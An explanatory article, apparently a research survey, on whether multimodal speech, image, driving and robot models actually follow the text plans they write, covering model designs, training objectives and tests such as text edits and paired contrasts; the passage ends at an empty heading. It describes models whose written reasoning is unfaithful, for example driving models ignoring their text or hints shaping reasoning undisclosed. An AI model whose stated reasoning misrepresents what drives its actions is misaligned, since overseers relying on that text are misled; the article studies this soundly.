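# Does a multimodal model's output follow its intermediate text plan?

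## What does it mean for an output to follow a text plan?

A multimodal model is an AI model that works with more than one kind of data, such as text and sound, pictures or the movements of a machine. Many multimodal models write text before they speak, draw, drive or move a robot arm. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, a subtask, a script or a prompt, depending on the field. *Text plan* is an umbrella term for any text that a model writes to guide a later non-text output.

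A model's output can resemble its text plan without depending on it, so the plan may not be an accurate account of what the model is about to do. People tend to read it as one because the plan comes first and the output usually resembles it.

### Scripts, refined prompts and reasoning traces

A *script* is a text plan that the model should speak word for word. For example, when someone asks a voice assistant how long to boil an egg, the model may write "seven minutes for a soft yolk" and then produce the sound of those words. Such a model is a *spoken language model*, a language model that takes in and produces speech. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more widely, to include models that handle speech without any text and models that listen to speech but answer in writing. Scripts are used by models that generate text and speech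 jointly. Many systems with speech output keep an explicit text stream to guide the sound, according to *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models* (2026).

Suppose a model is asked to draw a bowl that held seven apples before Tom ate four. A *unified multimodal model*, which both reads and generates text and images, can do the subtraction in writing and finish with "a bowl holding exactly three apples". *UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this closing description the *refined prompt*, meaning the part of the model's reasoning that states what the picture should show, as opposed to the intermediate thoughts that led there.

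*Vision-language-action models*, or VLAs, turn camera images and instructions into robot motions or vehicle trajectories. Some VLAs first write a *reasoning trace*, a text plan that gives observations, reasons and an intended action. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li et al., 2025) describes a robot told to put alphabet soup and butter in a basket. The model writes that it now needs to pick up the soup, but the arm grasps the cream cheese. A driving model's trace might read "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir et al., 2026) points out that this sentence implies both that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a cause of the slowing.

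Text plans vary a good deal in how much they specify. A script specifies every word, so an output that skips even one phrase departs from it. The refined prompt specifies the number of apples but not the colour of the bowl, and "slow down" doesn't specify how hard to brake.

### The side path

Let x stand for everything the model receives, z for the text plan and y for the speech, image or action. A model that writes first and acts afterwards works according to this product:

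p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | z, x)

The factor p(z | x) describes the writing of the text on the basis of the input. The factor p(y | z, x) describes the production of the output on the basis of the text and the input together. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, call this order "think-then-act". The same product appears, with other letters, in the driving study by Manalu and colleagues and in Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*

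The x in p(y | z, x) means the model still has the original input when it produces the output, so information can reach the output without passing through the text. Any such route is a *side path*. An image model drawing the bowl has the text "exactly three apples", but it also has the original puzzle, which contains the numbers seven and four. A car model that has just written "slow down" still has its camera frames, its speed and its recent course.

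A model can perform well using only inputs that bypass the text plan. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models on about 50,000 samples, varying which kinds of information each model received. One model received only written facts about the vehicle's state, history and route, with no images or written reasoning. Its planning scores matched or exceeded those of a model that received all of this information, including the images and reasoning. Ordinary training does not necessarily prevent a model from bypassing its text plan. *ARC* (2026) observes that a robot model can learn to write the required text and still predict its actions from vision.

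If no side path exists, p(y | z, x) reduces to p(y | z) and the text plan is a *bottleneck*, meaning that all information that affects the output has to pass through it. An older design for voice assistants comes close to this. It links a speech recogniser, a text model and a speech synthesiser in series, and the synthesiser receives only words. Arora and colleagues list the drawbacks of this design, including delay, errors that compound from one part to the next, and the loss of the tone of voice that marks a remark as sarcastic.

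A robot's movements can hardly depend on the text plan alone. "Pick up the soup" contains no coordinates, so the robot needs the camera to find the can. But we can reasonably require that the text determine the decision (soup rather than cream cheese), while the camera supplies the details of the movement.

### Consistency, dependence, faithfulness and usefulness

An output is *consistent* with its text plan if the two agree in meaning. Consistency is judged from the plan and the output alone, so anyone with the transcript and a recording can check it.

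*Causal dependence* means that changing the text plan, with everything else held fixed, changes the output. Establishing it requires an *intervention*, an experiment that edits, swaps or deletes the text plan and records the effect on the output. The notation do(z = z′) means replacing the text plan with z′, regardless of what the model would have written. Causal dependence exists if p(y | do(z = z′), x) varies with z′ for fixed x.

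Such dependence need not involve the text's meaning. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, inverted claims in the reasoning traces of DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model, such as by turning "grasp" into "release". This changed the gripper command in 19 to 27% of the edited steps, depending on the kind of claim. But replacing the trace with gibberish changed the command in 22% of steps, and deleting the trace changed it in 19%. None of the edits detectably altered how close the gripper came to its target. So the actions depended on the text, but apparently not on its meaning. A stronger property, *content sensitivity*, is causal dependence on what the text means, beyond its presence or wording. To isolate it, Manalu and colleagues compare the effect of changing a text's meaning with the effect of paraphrasing the same text, and count only the excess.

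*Faithfulness* means that the text plan reflects the process that in fact produced the output. In do-notation the test is to overwrite z and ask whether y changes in the way the new z specifies. Foutter and colleagues give the example of a car model whose trace ends in "lane keeping". If an experimenter overwrites this with "turn right", a right-turning trajectory has to come out, and the camera image must have no leftover channel through which it can restore the original course. Written as an equation, full faithfulness requires

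p(y | do(z = z′), x) = p(y | z′)

so that x has no further influence once the text is in place. Foutter and colleagues apply the same demand inside the trace, which they split into a scene description, a justification and a chosen manoeuvre, each depending only on the step before it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) also asks for completeness: a faithful text has to disclose every critical cause. A car that brakes partly for a pedestrian and partly for an unmentioned puddle would fall short of that, however well it responded to edits. Usage is not settled, and Wu and colleagues apply the word "faithfulness" to the match between a text plan and its physical outcome, which is consistency in the sense above.

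The idea predates these models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how a model reached its prediction, from plausible ones, which convince people. They imagined a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They argued that this may be the worst case because the judge will rely on the explanation. In their view, human judgement of an explanation cannot establish faithfulness, since a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A consistency check has the same weakness because it measures how well the text and output fit together to an observer. They also wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies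 and somebody will always find a counterexample. This seems right for text plans too, and the equation above is best read as one extreme of a scale.

*Usefulness*, which means that writing the text improves the results, is separate from all of these properties. Foutter and colleagues call useful reasoning "functional" and stress that it need not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg made a similar point earlier with an invented system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system but would learn nothing from its explanations about how it works.

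A model's decision can also depend on its text even when writing the text doesn't improve the decision. When Lin and colleagues replaced a model's own reasoning with incorrect reasoning, its F1 score on navigation decisions (a measure that combines precision and recall) fell from 72.14% to 11.84%, so the text clearly affected the decisions. But in the same study, writing the text first could make stronger models worse, and models trained to decide first and explain afterwards did better.

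### A car that writes "brake"

Suppose engineers test a driving model in 100 scenes. It writes "brake" in 50 of them and "continue" in the other 50. If it brakes in exactly the 50 scenes where it wrote "brake", its consistency is 100%.

Now suppose that the camera image leads to both the text and the action separately. An obstacle in view leads the model to write "brake" and also to brake, but the text has no effect on the action. In the notation above, p(y | z, x) = p(y | x). The engineers swap the texts, giving the model "continue" in the 50 scenes with an obstacle and "brake" in the 50 without. The car still brakes in the same 50 scenes as before, although text and action now disagree in all 100.

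A different car, in which the text alone controls the brakes, would produce the same log of 100 matching pairs, but the swap would reverse its behaviour in all 100 scenes. Nobody could tell the two cars apart by watching unedited runs, however many they watched. Faithfulness research on text-only models has reached the same conclusion. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) notes that an answer can agree with the intermediate text because a shortcut from the input happens to produce the same answer.

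Consistency is still worth checking because full faithfulness requires it. Foutter and colleagues prove that if a model produces its action only through the trace, a perfect judge will find every step consistent with what came before. The proof assumes that the model can do what the text describes. The converse fails, since a model may write a fully consistent trace and compute its action by a route that bypasses it. A mismatch therefore counts against full faithfulness, but a match doesn't establish it. Foutter and colleagues also use consistency as a training signal, through a critic named Pinocchio.

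Some real driving models behave like the toy car. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran three driving models in a simulator. One of them, ORION, followed its text more closely than the others, with agreement between 74 and 100% depending on the scenario and the distance to the obstacle. They then inserted a text that ORION had written while braking throughout a drive on an empty road. The predicted forward distance shrank by 0.437 metres on average, and by 0.429 metres when the words of that text were in random order, so ORION was not responding to the text's meaning. Manalu and colleagues report a similar result for AutoVLA, another driving model. On one benchmark, its trajectory went to the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes, but it changed little when they altered the meaning of the reasoning.

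Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. It agreed with its text less often than ORION did, but inserting sentences about a pedestrian or a car shortened its predicted path, and inserting an instruction to accelerate lengthened it. Some of the disagreement arose because the car had often already slowed to a crawl while the text still called for slowing down. The simulator looked unlike the model's training data, which probably weakened the model's vision and made the text more influential than it would be on a real road, so the tests are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

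### Ignoring the text and failing to carry it out

When the robot wrote "soup" and grasped the cream cheese, the text may have had no influence, and the arm would have gone to the cream cheese whatever the model had written. Or the text may have steered the arm, but the model lacked the skill to locate and grasp the can. These failures look alike from outside, but fixing the first requires a stronger link between text and action, while fixing the second requires better control of the robot's movements.

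Wu and colleagues lean towards lack of skill as the explanation. On familiar tasks, their model's text plans were always correct, and most failures arose when the action part did not execute the plan. This is suggestive evidence, but the same pattern would appear if the model ignored the text. Editing the plan could distinguish the two explanations. If someone changes "soup" to "butter", the model is using the text if the arm heads for the butter, even clumsily, and ignoring it if the arm still goes to the cream cheese.

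The same ambiguity applies to images. Yang and colleagues sorted the errors of an image model called Bagel and found that in 75.4% of them, the reasoning specified the right image but the model didn't produce it. Bagel may have trouble drawing an exact number of objects, or the numbers in the original puzzle may affect the image directly, without going through the reasoning. Giving Bagel only the refined prompt would help to show which explanation is right, because the original numbers could no longer affect the image.

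Failures tend to be easier to diagnose in speech. *VocalBench-zh* (2025), a test of spoken conversation in Mandarin, found voices that repeated phrases, left out fragments or broke off too early. A model that reads out half its script and stops was presumably using the script until then. In contrast, removing the written reasoning from the driving models of Song and colleagues barely affected their planning scores, which suggests that the models made little use of it. A supervisor can still learn what a model is attempting from text that it follows clumsily, but text that the model ignores may give no warning of what it will do next.

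## How does the text reach the speech, image or action?

The model's design determines how the text plan z gets to the part of the model that makes the output, and how much of the input x gets there too. The factor p(y | z, x) doesn't specify either. Most of these models are built on transformers, neural networks that process sequences of *tokens*. A text token is a word or part of a word, and other tokens can stand for a short slice of sound, a patch of a picture or a small movement. For each token, the network computes a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that summarises the token and its context.

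A model can pass on its text as words, as hidden states or as both. Hidden states may also contain information that a reader can't see in the words, drawn from the question, the camera image or anything else the network had processed by then. That information can affect the output without appearing in the text, even when the hidden states seem to be just another form of the text.

### Speech

Moshi, a conversational model from the research lab Kyutai, generates its speech and the matching text at almost the same time. It divides sound into 80-millisecond frames and encodes each frame as eight tokens, one for linguistic content and seven for acoustic detail. It also generates a text stream that *Moshi* (2024) calls the "inner monologue", a transcript of the model's own speech aligned with the sound word by word. English speech needs only three or four text tokens per second, but there are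 12.5 frames per second, so about 65% of the text stream is padding.

*RetroThinker* (2026) gives a short account of what happens at each frame. A large transformer takes in the user's audio, the text stream and Moshi's own audio, and predicts the next text token. A smaller transformer then predicts the eight audio tokens. Let V_s be all the tokens at frame s, with the text token V_{s,1} in first place, and let h_s be the output of the large transformer:

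h_s = Large(V_0, …, V_{s−1})

V_{s,k} ~ Small(h_s, V_{s,1}, …, V_{s,k−1}) for k > 1

The second line contains the new text token, so the token can affect the speech. It also contains h_s, which summarises the conversation so far, including the sound of the user's voice. Through h_s, this information can affect the speech without passing through the new text token.

Whichever stream runs ahead, text or audio, determines the content of the other. The network works as a speech synthesiser if engineers delay the audio, and as a speech recogniser if they delay the text. In conversation Moshi uses no delay, so the text token comes first within each frame, but nobody can read the next sentence in advance. In an early stage of training, the developers also shifted the text by up to 0.6 seconds in either direction and masked text tokens with a probability of 30%, so the network had to learn to predict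 sound when the text was late or missing.

Other models write their text further ahead of the speech. *FLM-Audio* (2025) keeps each sentence of the monologue in one piece, because splitting it into separately timed words weakens the language model. The text starts at about the same time as the voice but finishes sooner, and the text channel then stays idle until the voice catches up. Arora and colleagues describe SpeechGPT, which writes its whole answer before producing any speech.

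*Interleaved* models alternate between text and speech tokens in one sequence. GLM-4-Voice, for example, writes 13 text tokens, then 26 speech tokens (about two seconds of sound), then more text. *STITCH* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that designers choose this ratio so that the words always appear in the text before the model speaks them. A single network produces both kinds of token, and each speech token can draw on the user's speech, all the text so far and all earlier speech tokens. Speech can also influence the text, because speech tokens become part of the context for the next piece of text. According to *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models*, two models of this type write less accurate answers when they also have to speak.

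"Interleaved" can also describe models that alternate between text and speech during training but can later continue speech without writing any text. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (Chou, Zhou and Livescu, 2026) uses the term this way. Speech produced without text has no text plan to follow. The paper's own model takes in speech, then writes one word, speaks it, and moves on to the next.

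Chiang and colleagues also have a speech model write reasoning that it doesn't speak. The model writes each piece while the previous two seconds of sound are playing, which leaves time for up to 121 reasoning tokens on their hardware. One version speaks before it reasons to avoid any delay, so its opening words cannot depend on the reasoning.

The *thinker–talker* design uses two networks. The thinker is a language model that takes in text, sound, images and video and writes the script. The talker turns the script into speech tokens. Alibaba's Qwen team has released several versions, which differ in what the talker receives.

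In the oldest of these, the talker receives both the words and the thinker's hidden states, and it shares the thinker's record of the conversation. According to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the talker needs the hidden states because it has to start speaking before the text is complete, and they give an early indication of the tone. It also needs the words because the hidden states mainly encode meaning, so words that sound different, such as "sofa" and "couch", may have similar hidden states.

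*SHANKS* (2025) adapts this model to reason silently. Normally, the talker converts everything the thinker generates to speech. To keep the reasoning silent, the adapted model passes the talker only the reply's tokens and their hidden states. The reasoning can still affect the voice, because the thinker computes those hidden states after generating the reasoning.

Qwen3-Omni no longer gives the talker the thinker's hidden states for text. According to the speech generation section of the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the talker receives the text of earlier turns, the current text as it arrives, and multimodal representations. The report's overview says that the talker "conditions only on audio and visual multimodal features", which on its own suggests that it gets no text. The developers reason that words carry practically the same information as their vector representations, while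 the sound features help the talker preserve things like a speaker's tone in translation. The change also lets outside software, such as a safety filter, alter the text before the talker receives it.

If such software changed "seven minutes" to "nine minutes" in the answer about the egg, Qwen2.5-Omni's talker could receive the word "nine" along with hidden states that the thinker computed for "seven". This wouldn't happen if the thinker processed the edited sentence first. Qwen3-Omni avoids this conflict, but the text still isn't its talker's only input, because the talker also receives features of the user's question. These features probably affect the tone more than the words, since the question doesn't contain the answer.

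The talker of Qwen3.5-Omni has the same inputs, plus its own prompt describing the voice. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the model also merges text and speech into one interleaved stream, in which the share of the speech produced so far may never exceed the share of the text written so far. If an answer has T text tokens and S speech tokens in total, and the model has produced t and s of them, then s/S ≤ t/T. The developers introduced this method to reduce skipped words, mispronunciations and misread numbers.

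### Images

The simplest way to draw from a text plan is to use two separate models. A language model rewrites the user's request as a detailed prompt, and an image generator receives only that prompt, so anything the language model leaves out can't affect the image. In the apple example, the generator would never receive the seven or the four.

A unified multimodal model keeps everything in one context. Bagel, an open model from ByteDance, has two transformers, one for understanding text and images and one for drawing. They share attention, the operation that lets one token take in information from others, at every layer. The drawing transformer starts from noise and gradually turns it into a picture. At each step it can attend to all earlier tokens, including the original request, the intermediate thoughts, the refined prompt and any pictures the user supplied.

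In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) chose this design over one in which a language model passes a small number of internal vectors to a separate image generator, because compressing a long context into a few vectors could lose information. They call that connection a bottleneck, but it isn't one in the sense used here because the vectors aren't readable text.

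T2I-R1 (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also writes a text plan for the whole picture, then generates the picture patch by patch. The paper treats these steps as two levels of reasoning.

The contrast between separate and unified designs can be written compactly. Yang and colleagues write R_t for the intermediate thoughts in the reasoning R, and R_p for the refined prompt. In normal use, a model M turns the original request P into reasoning and an image within one context:

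[R, I] = M(P), where R = [R_t, R_p]

They can also discard P and R_t and start again from the refined prompt alone:

I = M(R_p)

This makes a unified model behave like a rewriter and a separate image generator without changing its weights, and it improved the accuracy of all eight models tested.

### Actions

AutoVLA, a driving model, has action tokens that each represent a short piece of movement. It writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with action tokens. The driving models that Manalu and colleagues studied receive written background information as well as camera frames and the vehicle's recent motion, which gives them another way to choose an action without relying on the reasoning.

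DeepThinkVLA, the robot-arm model from the previous section, also keeps the image, instruction and reasoning in one context, but it produces a block of ten actions in a single pass. After ten steps, it takes a new image and writes new reasoning. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, chose this model because anyone with access to the software can read and replace the text before the model computes the actions. They note that other robot models use predicted images or internal vectors as intermediate steps, which a person cannot rewrite. Replacing the text in DeepThinkVLA may still have side effects. In a check on a single state, putting back the same text the model had just written changed the first action by up to 0.024, about a quarter of that action's largest translation component.

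Wu and colleagues trained a robot model that switches between writing and acting. It writes a list of subtasks, marks the completed ones and identifies the next. It then acts, and determines when to switch back to writing. Each action depends on the latest camera image, the instruction and the most recent text, which may be many steps old.

This robot produces its movements by diffusion, which refines random noise into a smooth sequence. Two driving models, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, also use diffusion. In both, a language model called the backbone writes one sentence linking a cause to a manoeuvre, and a separate action module produces the trajectory. The backbone, which has processed both the camera frames and the sentence, guides the action module.

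ORION connects its text to the action less directly. Its language model answers several rounds of questions about the scene, then produces a special planning token. The planner receives this token's vector but not the words, so the text can influence the trajectory only by changing that vector, which can also carry information directly from the cameras. OmniDrive, another driving model, does not condition its planning head on its reasoning, so editing its text cannot change the trajectory, though the text may still describe the drive correctly.

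### The training objective

Developers usually train these models on examples that contain an input x, a text z\* and an output y\*. The standard objective is a weighted sum of two penalties:

L = λ_text · [−log p(z\* | x)] + λ_out · [−log p(y\* | z\*, x)]

Each penalty is small when the model assigns a high probability to the example. The first trains the model to write the right text, and the second trains it to produce the right output given that text. Wu and colleagues used this form for their robot, with weights that add up to 1. Moshi's developers gave the text the same weight as all the audio tokens combined. Deng and colleagues weighted Bagel's text loss at 0.25 and its image loss at 1. The image loss measures squared error instead of a log-probability.

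Neither penalty in L measures whether the model's output matches the text the model itself wrote, a point Wu and colleagues make about their robot. The output term always uses the text from the dataset and compares the model's output with the recorded output.

The text and output agree in the training examples, but this may not teach a model to make its output follow the text, because a person or another model often derived the text from the output. Moshi's developers obtained its text stream by transcribing recordings. Wu and colleagues had Google's Gemini model watch videos of completed robot tasks and write the subtasks. For image editing, Deng and colleagues showed a model the pictures before and after the edit and asked it to write the reasoning. In their examples for drawing from text, an image generator made the pictures from detailed written prompts, so the text did determine the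 image. However, Bagel also had the original request in its context when it learned from these examples.

The objective encourages a model to use the text when the text helps to predict the output. Suppose a robot should pick up either the soup or the butter, both are equally likely given the image and instruction, and the text specifies which. A model that ignores the text can give the right choice a probability of only 1/2 on average, so its average penalty is at least log 2, or about 0.69. A model that uses the text can reduce this penalty to zero. But if the robot always takes the soup first in the training examples, a model can predict the choice from the image and instruction alone, so it can reach zero penalty without using the text.

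The most a model can reduce its average loss by using the text is the conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X), which measures how much the text reveals about the output beyond what the input already reveals. For a script this is large, because a question about boiling eggs hardly determines the exact words of the answer. For driving it may be small, because a car's speed and recent course often come close to determining where it will be a few seconds later. The training objective therefore rewards a talker for using its script much more than it rewards a driving model for using its reasoning.

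Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring what it produces, can change these incentives. Jiang and colleagues score the images that T2I-R1 generates and use the scores to improve both the written plan and the drawing. This rewards plans that lead to better pictures, but the model can also score well when its plan is bad if it draws a good picture that doesn't follow the plan.

### Side paths and editing

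Editing the text requires access to it before the model computes the output, and enough time to make the change. Speech allows the least time. Qwen3-Omni can in theory produce its first sound 234 milliseconds after receiving audio, so software could check the text, but a person would have to pause the system to do so. The table shows what each design allows in principle.

| Design | Text plan | Side paths | Could a person edit the text first? |
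|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Script, word by word | User's audio and Moshi's earlier speech | Hardly: the sound follows within the same 80 ms frame |
| GLM-4-Voice | Script, 13 tokens at a time | User's speech and earlier speech tokens | Yes, by pausing between pieces |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Script | Thinker's hidden states and the conversation history | Yes, but the thinker should process the edited text again |
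| Qwen3-Omni, Qwen3.5-Omni | Script | Audio and visual features, conversation history | Yes, by pausing the text before it reaches the talker |
| Separate rewriter and image generator | Refined prompt | None | Yes |
| Bagel, T2I-R1 | Reasoning with a refined prompt | Original request; in Bagel also any input images | Yes, but the original request stays in context |
| AutoVLA | Reasoning trace | Camera frames, recent motion, written background | Yes |
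| DeepThinkVLA | Reasoning trace | Camera image and instruction | Yes, before each block of ten actions |
| Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5 | One sentence giving a cause and a manoeuvre | Camera frames, recent motion | Yes, before the action module runs |
| ORION | Answers to questions about the scene | Camera information in the planning vector | Yes, before the model computes the planning vector |
| OmniDrive | Written reasoning | Everything the planning head uses | Yes, but without any effect on the trajectory |

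## How can one measure whether the output follows the text?

Some methods measure consistency by comparing the output with the text plan. Others change the text, the input or the training and record what happens to the output, which can give evidence of causal dependence. Researchers developed most methods of the second kind for text-only models, and recent work has cast doubt on several of them.

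### Reading the output back

To compare speech with its script, researchers run the sound through a speech recogniser and match the transcript against the script. The usual score is the *word error rate*:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in the script. S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, counted in the alignment that needs the fewest corrections. If the script is "seven minutes for a soft yolk" and the transcript reads "seventy minutes for soft yolk", there is one substitution and one deletion in six words, so the rate is 33%. Speech that continues after the script ends adds insertions, which can push the rate above 100%. All words count equally, so replacing "seven" with "seventy" raises the rate as much as replacing "a" with "the", even though only the first changes the cooking time.

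In *TELEVAL*, a test of spoken conversation in Chinese, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply this method to models that produce text and speech together. They report 1 − WER for English and the same score over characters for Chinese. They warn that transcription errors can contribute to the measured mismatch. A recogniser may transcribe a clear word wrongly, or it may produce the right word from a slurred sound and hide a real error. Running the same recogniser on people reading the same scripts would give a rough estimate of the error it adds.

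For images, a common check is to turn the refined prompt into questions. "A bowl holding exactly three apples" becomes "Is there a bowl?" and "How many apples are in it?" A model that reads images answers the questions, and the score is the share of answers that match the prompt. The questions have to come from the refined prompt, not from the user's request. If the multimodal model subtracts wrongly and writes "four apples" in the refined prompt, a picture of four apples follows that prompt but would fail questions based on the request. The model that answers the questions can also miscount.

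For trajectories, Manalu and colleagues have a language model label the direction stated in the text, then check which side the trajectory ends on. This rule is simple and easy to verify, but it covers only left and right. It can also give the wrong result when a car nudges left on a road that bends right, because the car may still end up on the right.

A judge model can handle richer descriptions. Foutter and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the camera view, an overhead drawing of the trajectory and a speed profile, and its verdicts matched the human majority in 87 to 95% of cases. Accuracy can vary with the type of error. *C2-Faith* (2026) replaced single steps in correct written solutions with plausible but illogical ones, and judges' accuracy ranged from 81 to 100% across the kinds of change.

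Judge errors matter most when real mismatches are rare. Let c be the true share of consistent pairs, a the probability that the judge accepts a consistent pair, and b the probability that it accepts an inconsistent one. The judge will report a consistency of

ac + b(1 − c)

If c is 95%, a is 90% and b is 10%, the reported figure is 86%. The judge flags about 14 of every 100 pairs as mismatches, and more than nine of those actually match.

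Some agreement also arises by chance. A car that goes straight in 90% of scenes and writes "keep lane" in 90% of scenes would match its text 82% of the time even if the two were unrelated. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

which is 0 for this car and 1 for perfect agreement.

### Editing the text

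Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the standard interventions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They had a large language model write out its reasoning on multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, then changed that reasoning in four ways.

In the first test, *early answering*, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. Let m(f) be the share of answers that stay the same when the model has only the first fraction f of its reasoning. The score is the area over this curve:

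AOC = ∫₀¹ [1 − m(f)] df

A score of zero means the reasoning never changed the answer. The scores ranged from 0.02 on easy school science to 0.44 on algebra word problems, so the same model relied on its text far more for some tasks than for others.

They also inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue reasoning from there. This test ranked the tasks in almost the same order. But a model that continues reasoning can correct the mistake, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that it ignored the text.

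The other two tests concerned why reasoning helps. Replacing the reasoning with *filler* dots did not raise accuracy above the level without reasoning, which suggests that extra computing time alone does not explain the benefit. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely changed accuracy, so its exact wording probably did not carry hidden useful information. Lanham and colleagues meant each test to rule out one way the reasoning could be unfaithful, but they acknowledged that they could not check the tests against the model's real reasoning because they had no independent view of it.

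Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, separated the influence of the text from that of the question. Suppose question x₀ leads to reasoning z₀, and an altered question x₁ leads to z₁. Let Y_ij be the score of the answer when the model receives question i with reasoning j. Then:

indirect effect = E[Y₀₀ − Y₀₁]

direct effect = E[Y₀₀ − Y₁₀]

Swapping the reasoning while keeping the question gives the indirect effect. Swapping the question while keeping the reasoning gives the direct effect, which measures how much the question influences the answer without going through the reasoning. In one example, the question is whether Poseidon is similar to Vulcan, and the substituted reasoning explains that Poseidon and Neptune are both gods of the sea. A model that relied on the reasoning alone would switch its answer from no to yes. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the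 time when it received altered reasoning.

Manalu and colleagues adapted such edits to driving models. The table applies them to the text "slow down for the pedestrian".

| Edit | New text | What a changed trajectory suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | None | The model reacts to the absence of text |
| Filler | Dots of the same length | The model needs real words in that place |
| Negate | "There is no need to slow down", from a fixed template | The stated decision may matter |
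| Mistake | "Speed up because the road is clear", written by another model | The stated decision may matter |
| Swap | "Turn left at the junction", from another scene | The stated decision may matter |
| Paraphrase | "Reduce speed because someone is crossing" | The model reacts to wording |

The edited and unedited runs use the same random seed, so chance variation in sampling doesn't masquerade as an effect of the text.

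### The paired contrast

A negated sentence differs from the original in wording as well as meaning. Inserting text that the model didn't write may also disturb the model. The *paired contrast* is meant to remove these other influences.

Let a_self be the trajectory that follows from the model's own text, and a_T the trajectory after edit T. The raw effect in scene s is the distance between them:

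d_T(s) = D(a_T, a_self)

D can be the average displacement error (ADE), the average distance in metres between matching points of two trajectories. Suppose the raw effect is the sum of a part due to meaning, m_T, and a part due to wording and insertion, w. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so its raw effect is w alone. Subtracting one from the other leaves the effect of meaning:

Δ_T(s) = d_T(s) − d_paraphrase(s) = (m_T + w) − w = m_T

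Manalu and colleagues do the subtraction for each scene and average the differences. To put the average on a scale, they divide it by the distance the trajectory moves when they blank the camera input.

For example, suppose negating the text moves a car's trajectory by 0.9 m, paraphrasing it moves the trajectory by 0.3 m, and blanking the cameras moves it by 3.0 m. The paired contrast is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 m, which is the shift due to the change in meaning. This is 0.6 / 3.0 = 20% of the shift from blanking the cameras.

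This doesn't mean that the text accounts for 20% of the decision. If a model hardly uses its cameras, the denominator is small, and even a weak response to text can give a high percentage. The percentage can also be low for a car that correctly follows "nudge left", because it may need to move only half a metre.

The derivation also treats distances as if they simply added up, which they needn't. The triangle inequality guarantees only that

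|d_T − d_paraphrase| ≤ D(a_T, a_paraphrase)

If negation moves the car 0.3 m to the left and the paraphrase moves it 0.3 m to the right, the contrast is zero even though the two paths are 0.6 m apart. A contrast near zero is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it seems. A clearly positive contrast is good evidence that the text's meaning affects the path, provided the edit didn't change much more of the wording than the paraphrase did.

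The contrast measures how far the trajectory moved but not whether it moved the way the new text specifies. *Breaking the Chain* describes a stricter test for text-only models whose intermediate text implies exactly one decision. A case passes only if the decision matches the model's own text before the edit and the new text after it. The share of cases that meet the first condition but not the second shows how often a model only appears consistent. A driving version would require the car to go left when the model writes "left" and right when someone changes that word to "right".

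### Changing the input

Researchers can also change the scene and let the model write and act again. Manalu and colleagues remove an object that the model gave as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images. They use editing software that also removes shadows and reflections, and they discard scenes where traces remain, such as the glare of a removed car's taillights. Foutter and colleagues instead edit hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 scenes.

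If the text stops mentioning the truck and the car stops swerving, the camera input may still have changed the text and the steering separately, as with the car that writes "brake". A change in only one of them is more informative. If the output changes while the text stays the same, information must have reached the output without going through the text.

Song and colleagues found a clear case in which the output did not follow the text. They mirrored the written record of a car's recent sideways movement and left the images unchanged. The planned direction reversed, but the model's text still supported the original direction in every sample they inspected.

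Moving a model's text from one input to another can reveal an influence that the text doesn't mention. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a text-only model questions with hints towards a wrong answer. They collected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then gave the same model the questions without the hints, along with increasingly long portions of this reasoning. The hinted answer usually became more likely as the portions got longer, so the hint had shaped the reasoning in ways a reader would struggle to spot.

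Some tests count reasoning as unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems right if faithfulness only requires the answer to depend on the text, but not if the text must also disclose every critical cause.

### Training with and without the text

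Another approach is to train one copy of a model to write before it acts and another to act directly. Song and colleagues did this and found that written reasoning barely affected planning scores measured three seconds ahead. The scores were 92.56 out of 100 with reasoning and 92.58 without it.

Manalu and colleagues object that such a comparison can't determine whether the first copy's trajectory depends on its text, because nobody edited that text. The first copy might use its text while the second gets the same information from the car's speed and history. Conversely, learning to write about pedestrians may improve how a network represents the scene, and so its driving, even if its trajectory doesn't depend on the text.

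### Looking inside the model

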